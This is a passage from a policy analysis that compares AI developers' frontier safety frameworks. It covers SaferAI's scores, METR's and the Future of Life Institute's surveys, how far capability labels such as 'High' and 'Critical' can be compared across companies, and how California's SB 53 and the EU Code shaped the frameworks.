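| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Predates both | Critical thresholds | 1 | Few | None reported | ? |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, 2025 or earlier | ? | Numeric risk score | ? | None reported | Part of the score | ? |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, 2025 or earlier | ? | Likelihood and severity in words | 4 | None reported | In words | ? |

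Seven of the nine developers use capability tiers or refer to them. The dangers they cover also overlap heavily. According to METR, developers most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Coverage of harmful manipulation varies more. Anthropic has two tiers for it and Google DeepMind has one exploratory level, while OpenAI has none and Meta does not include it in its main risk areas.

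The levels also measure different things. OpenAI describes what a model could help somebody do, Meta asks how much the model would contribute to a particular scenario, and Google DeepMind refers to the expected harm. A model could move up one company's scale but not another's, even if both ran the same tests.

NVIDIA and Cohere are the exceptions. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood by severity and by "observability", and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. Both formats are closer to an estimate of risk than a capability tier is. However, METR found no capability thresholds in either company's framework, and both companies focus more on risks in particular uses of AI than on catastrophes. NVIDIA's score also doesn't seem to be tied to any detailed scenario, so it can rank risks but doesn't give their probability.

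### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, the non-profit that built the models of cyberattack risk, has compared the frameworks in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the twelve frameworks that companies published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

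A company got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers take as a sign that companies could do much better with practices that already exist.

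A composite of the best practices developers have published scores 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, so developers could probably improve their governance by adopting each other's practices. They can also copy banks and nuclear operators, which have long had risk officers and audit committees. The composite scores only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, and 23% on setting a risk tolerance. A company could adopt all of these practices and still have no numerical limit on the risk it will accept.

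Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. The study's appendix breaks the definition of a tolerance into three parts. A company can describe the most risk it will accept in words, it can attach a probability to a scenario described in words, or it can put numbers on both probability and severity:

| Developer | Overall score | Risk tolerance | Defined in words | Partly in numbers | Fully in numbers |
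|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
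| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even the three scores of 10% for partly numerical tolerances are generous, because none of the three developers gives a probability. Meta received its 10% for expressing hope that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, received theirs for putting numbers on severe harm.

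The total for risk tolerance depends heavily on these numerical parts. The definition counts for 80% of it, split equally among the three parts, and the process for choosing a tolerance counts for the other 20%. A company that defined its tolerance perfectly in words, and did nothing else, would therefore score

0.8 × ⅓ ≈ 27%.

All twelve companies scored below 25%, mostly because they didn't give numbers. Most, but not all, also described their risk tolerance badly. Google DeepMind got only 10% for its wording because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, whereas Meta got 75% for listing the specific catastrophes it wants to prevent.

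Some of the scoring is debatable. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, much as OpenAI put numbers on severe harm. OpenAI got 10% for a partly numerical tolerance but xAI got nothing, possibly because its figures covered only malicious use and the criterion requires a tolerance for every risk. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable evaluators could disagree, and they publish their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others can check it.

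The study also has larger limits. It grades written commitments, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. It checks whether a commitment exists, not its quality, so a threshold set far too high can still earn a good mark. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

The study is also out of date on the documents that matter most for the two regimes. For Anthropic, the researchers scored the May 2025 version of the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive than the new compliance framework. The current frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI came later. The scores are a good baseline for 2025 but give little evidence about what companies write now that the law requires frameworks.

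### Where the surveys disagree

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated on 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies but gives no scores. It records which elements each policy contains and quotes the relevant passages. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. These counts make the industry look much more uniform than SaferAI's scores do, because a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

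The newer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index compares the frameworks with the EU Code, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The reviewers gave Anthropic's frameworks a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Mistral, which has published no framework, got an F.

The surveys differ most over xAI's old limits on forbidden answers and dishonesty. METR singled out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also credited xAI with quantitative thresholds, but criticized it for not saying what would happen if a model breached them. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 10% for numerical capability thresholds and 0% for numerical safeguard thresholds. They wrote that no company had specified a measurable safeguard threshold, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

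xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions looks very much like such a threshold. The researchers may have given it no credit because it covered only biology and chemistry, and because xAI didn't link it to any level of capability. Even so, 0% seems harsh for one of the few safeguard limits that an outsider could have checked against a published result.

The Future of Life Institute's two editions also differ on what counts as a risk tolerance, though both describe the same August 2025 xAI document. In its 2025 mapping, the institute listed xAI's limits on answers and dishonesty as the company's risk tolerance. In 2026 it listed the 100 deaths and $1 billion instead, and moved the limits to the section on putting the tolerance into practice. Neither figure is a tolerance in SaferAI's sense, because neither gives the probability of a catastrophe.

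The index isn't fully current either. The institute assessed xAI's August 2025 framework, which xAI had already replaced in December, and OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework rather than the compliance document OpenAI published six days before the evidence cut-off. None of the three organisations has yet compared all the companies' current compliance documents.

The surveys differ only slightly on how Google DeepMind and Meta rank. Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers give Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Differences that small could easily come from the choice of criteria. More importantly, the surveys agree that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds. The institute says this weakness has persisted since its earlier editions, and it recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds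 with quantitative ones tied to risk.

### Whether one company's "High" is another's

OpenAI and Microsoft both use the labels "High" and "Critical" for dangerous capabilities, which makes them a good test of whether readers can compare levels by name. METR quotes OpenAI's definitions for biological and chemical weapons, from the Preparedness Framework, alongside Microsoft's for all CBRN weapons. Applying both sets to four hypothetical models gives these results:

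| What the model can do | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Help a science graduate make and use a known biological agent | High | High |
| Help somebody with hardly any skill do the same | High | Critical |
| Help only experts, with a new agent that isn't highly dangerous | Below High | High |
| Help a science graduate make and use a radiological weapon, and nothing else | Not covered | High |

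The labels match for only one of the four. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices with known agents, however unskilled the novices are. Microsoft raises such a model to Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for low-skilled people. Some models that OpenAI rates High would therefore be one level higher on Microsoft's scale.

Microsoft's definition also requires help with delivering the weapon, which OpenAI's doesn't mention. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, in the version METR quotes, also covered creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High if it was excellent at laboratory work but useless for dispersing a pathogen, while Microsoft and Anthropic could find that the same model didn't meet their criteria.

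Numbered tiers are no easier to compare. OpenAI's Tier 2 for CBRN covers help for novices with known threats, and Tier 3 covers new threats. Anthropic's compliance framework has only two tiers, which the Future of Life Institute lists as the production of known weapons and then of new ones. If Anthropic numbers them in that order, its Tier 1 roughly corresponds to OpenAI's Tier 2. An OpenAI model labeled "below Tier 2" would then be unable to meaningfully help a novice make a known pathogen, while an Anthropic model with the same label might be able to. The two companies wrote these documents for the same laws within about six months of each other.

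Readers can compare the descriptions of risk levels instead of the labels, and some descriptions are similar. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CBRN-3 both concern people with a basic technical background. But OpenAI requires "meaningful" help and Anthropic required that the model "significantly" help, and neither term is defined by a number. If novices completed 20% of a laboratory protocol on their own and 30% with a model, one company could reasonably call the 10-point increase meaningful, while the other could reasonably conclude that the model did not help significantly. Until companies publish which results would count as crossing a threshold, they could reach different findings even if they used the same wording.

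### What changed when the law required a framework

OpenAI has a voluntary framework from before SB 53, the Preparedness Framework, and a compliance framework from after it, the Frontier Governance Framework. Comparing them gives some idea of what the law changed. For biological and chemical weapons, it changed very little. The Preparedness Framework's descriptions of High and Critical reappear almost word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the Frontier Governance Framework, which adds a Tier 1 for models that give little help.

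OpenAI lowered its threshold for severe harm from thousands of deaths or grave injuries to SB 53's figure of more than 50 deaths. It kept the same descriptions of dangerous models, though one would expect a much lower threshold to cover less capable models too.

An attack that kills 60 people might need much less help from a model than one that kills 2,000. OpenAI could reply that a model able to guide a novice to a known pathogen is dangerous at either scale. That is fair, but it implies that the harm figure had little influence on where OpenAI set its threshold.

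OpenAI's compliance document also gives no numbers for self-improvement in its loss-of-control tiers, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level for self-improvement partly as a fivefold speed-up in AI progress. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar difference at Anthropic, whose compliance framework has qualitative thresholds, while its voluntary policy also has a partly quantitative test for automated research.

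Both companies therefore make their most precise statement about AI research in the document they didn't write for the law. Legal caution is one possible reason, since SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. Or the companies may simply have seen less need to define faster research precisely in a compliance document, because it isn't itself one of the harms that SB 53 lists.

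The law and the Code had a clearer effect on which risks the companies cover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Its compliance document adds tiers for loss of control in general and a short section on manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation, which are not among the main thresholds of its current voluntary policy. OpenAI also added a statement that it estimates the probability of harm, but it gave no estimate.

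When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that much of the document reflected practices it had followed for years. It supported SB 53 partly because the law left developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. It expected the law to make companies' commitments more durable, since they could no longer abandon them "quietly". If that is right, the law mainly affects how easily a company can drop its framework, not how the company expresses risk.

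The timing also suggests that the law followed the practice. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the first edition of its survey, in August 2024. When California's legislature later asked developers to describe their thresholds, most of them already had some.

Companies may have started adjusting their wording before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Both revisions came after the EU published its Code and shortly before California's governor signed SB 53. Companies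 might well choose looser wording if they expected regulators to hold them to it, but neither company explained its changes, and there could be other reasons.

### Why the frameworks resemble one another

Some of the similarity comes from copying. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), so later companies had its document to work from. In the March 2026 version, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, Anthropic decides whether to accept a remaining risk based on "the scale and probability of harm", by reviewing "risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's May framework uses both phrases, and xAI's June framework uses the one about tiers.

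The resemblance goes beyond single phrases. Anthropic and OpenAI both define their tiers for loss of control by how autonomous a model is, how well it can deceive, and whether it might take unsanctioned action. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's drafters had read Anthropic's framework, though both companies may have worked from the same unpublished draft.

When OpenAI writes that it considers the probability of harm, the phrase looks like evidence that somebody at OpenAI estimates probabilities. It is much weaker evidence if the company took the phrase from a competitor's compliance document.

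Another common source is the EU Code. OpenAI's definition of cyber risk closely matches the one in METR's framework template, including the phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". METR drew primarily on the Code for its template, so both definitions probably come from the Code. METR also put the template into the public domain, so any company can copy it without asking or giving credit.

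METR also influenced the frameworks by proposing responsible scaling policies in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges in its compliance document that it draws on that proposal. METR then surveyed companies' policies and used the survey as a secondary source for its template. Companies that use the template are therefore partly copying one another through METR.

SB 53 encourages uniformity by requiring a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Because the field has few formal standards, the consensus is mostly what the leading companies already do. A developer that describes its models in capability tiers can therefore cite most of its competitors, but it would have no such consensus to cite if it published a probability of catastrophe.

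Although the laws leave the format open, a legal team that doesn't know what a regulator will accept has good reason to copy a document that a competitor has published without getting into trouble. The Code does little to discourage this, since a company can comply with a one-word risk estimate.

The shared origins also make the companies' agreement on capability tiers weaker evidence that tiers are the best way to express severe risk. The agreement would be good evidence if a dozen companies had reached it separately, but these companies read the same proposal and one another's policies, and some now use the same sentences. Their agreement shows that tiers are practical and acceptable to companies, which is a much weaker reason to think that tiers tell the public what it needs to know about risk.
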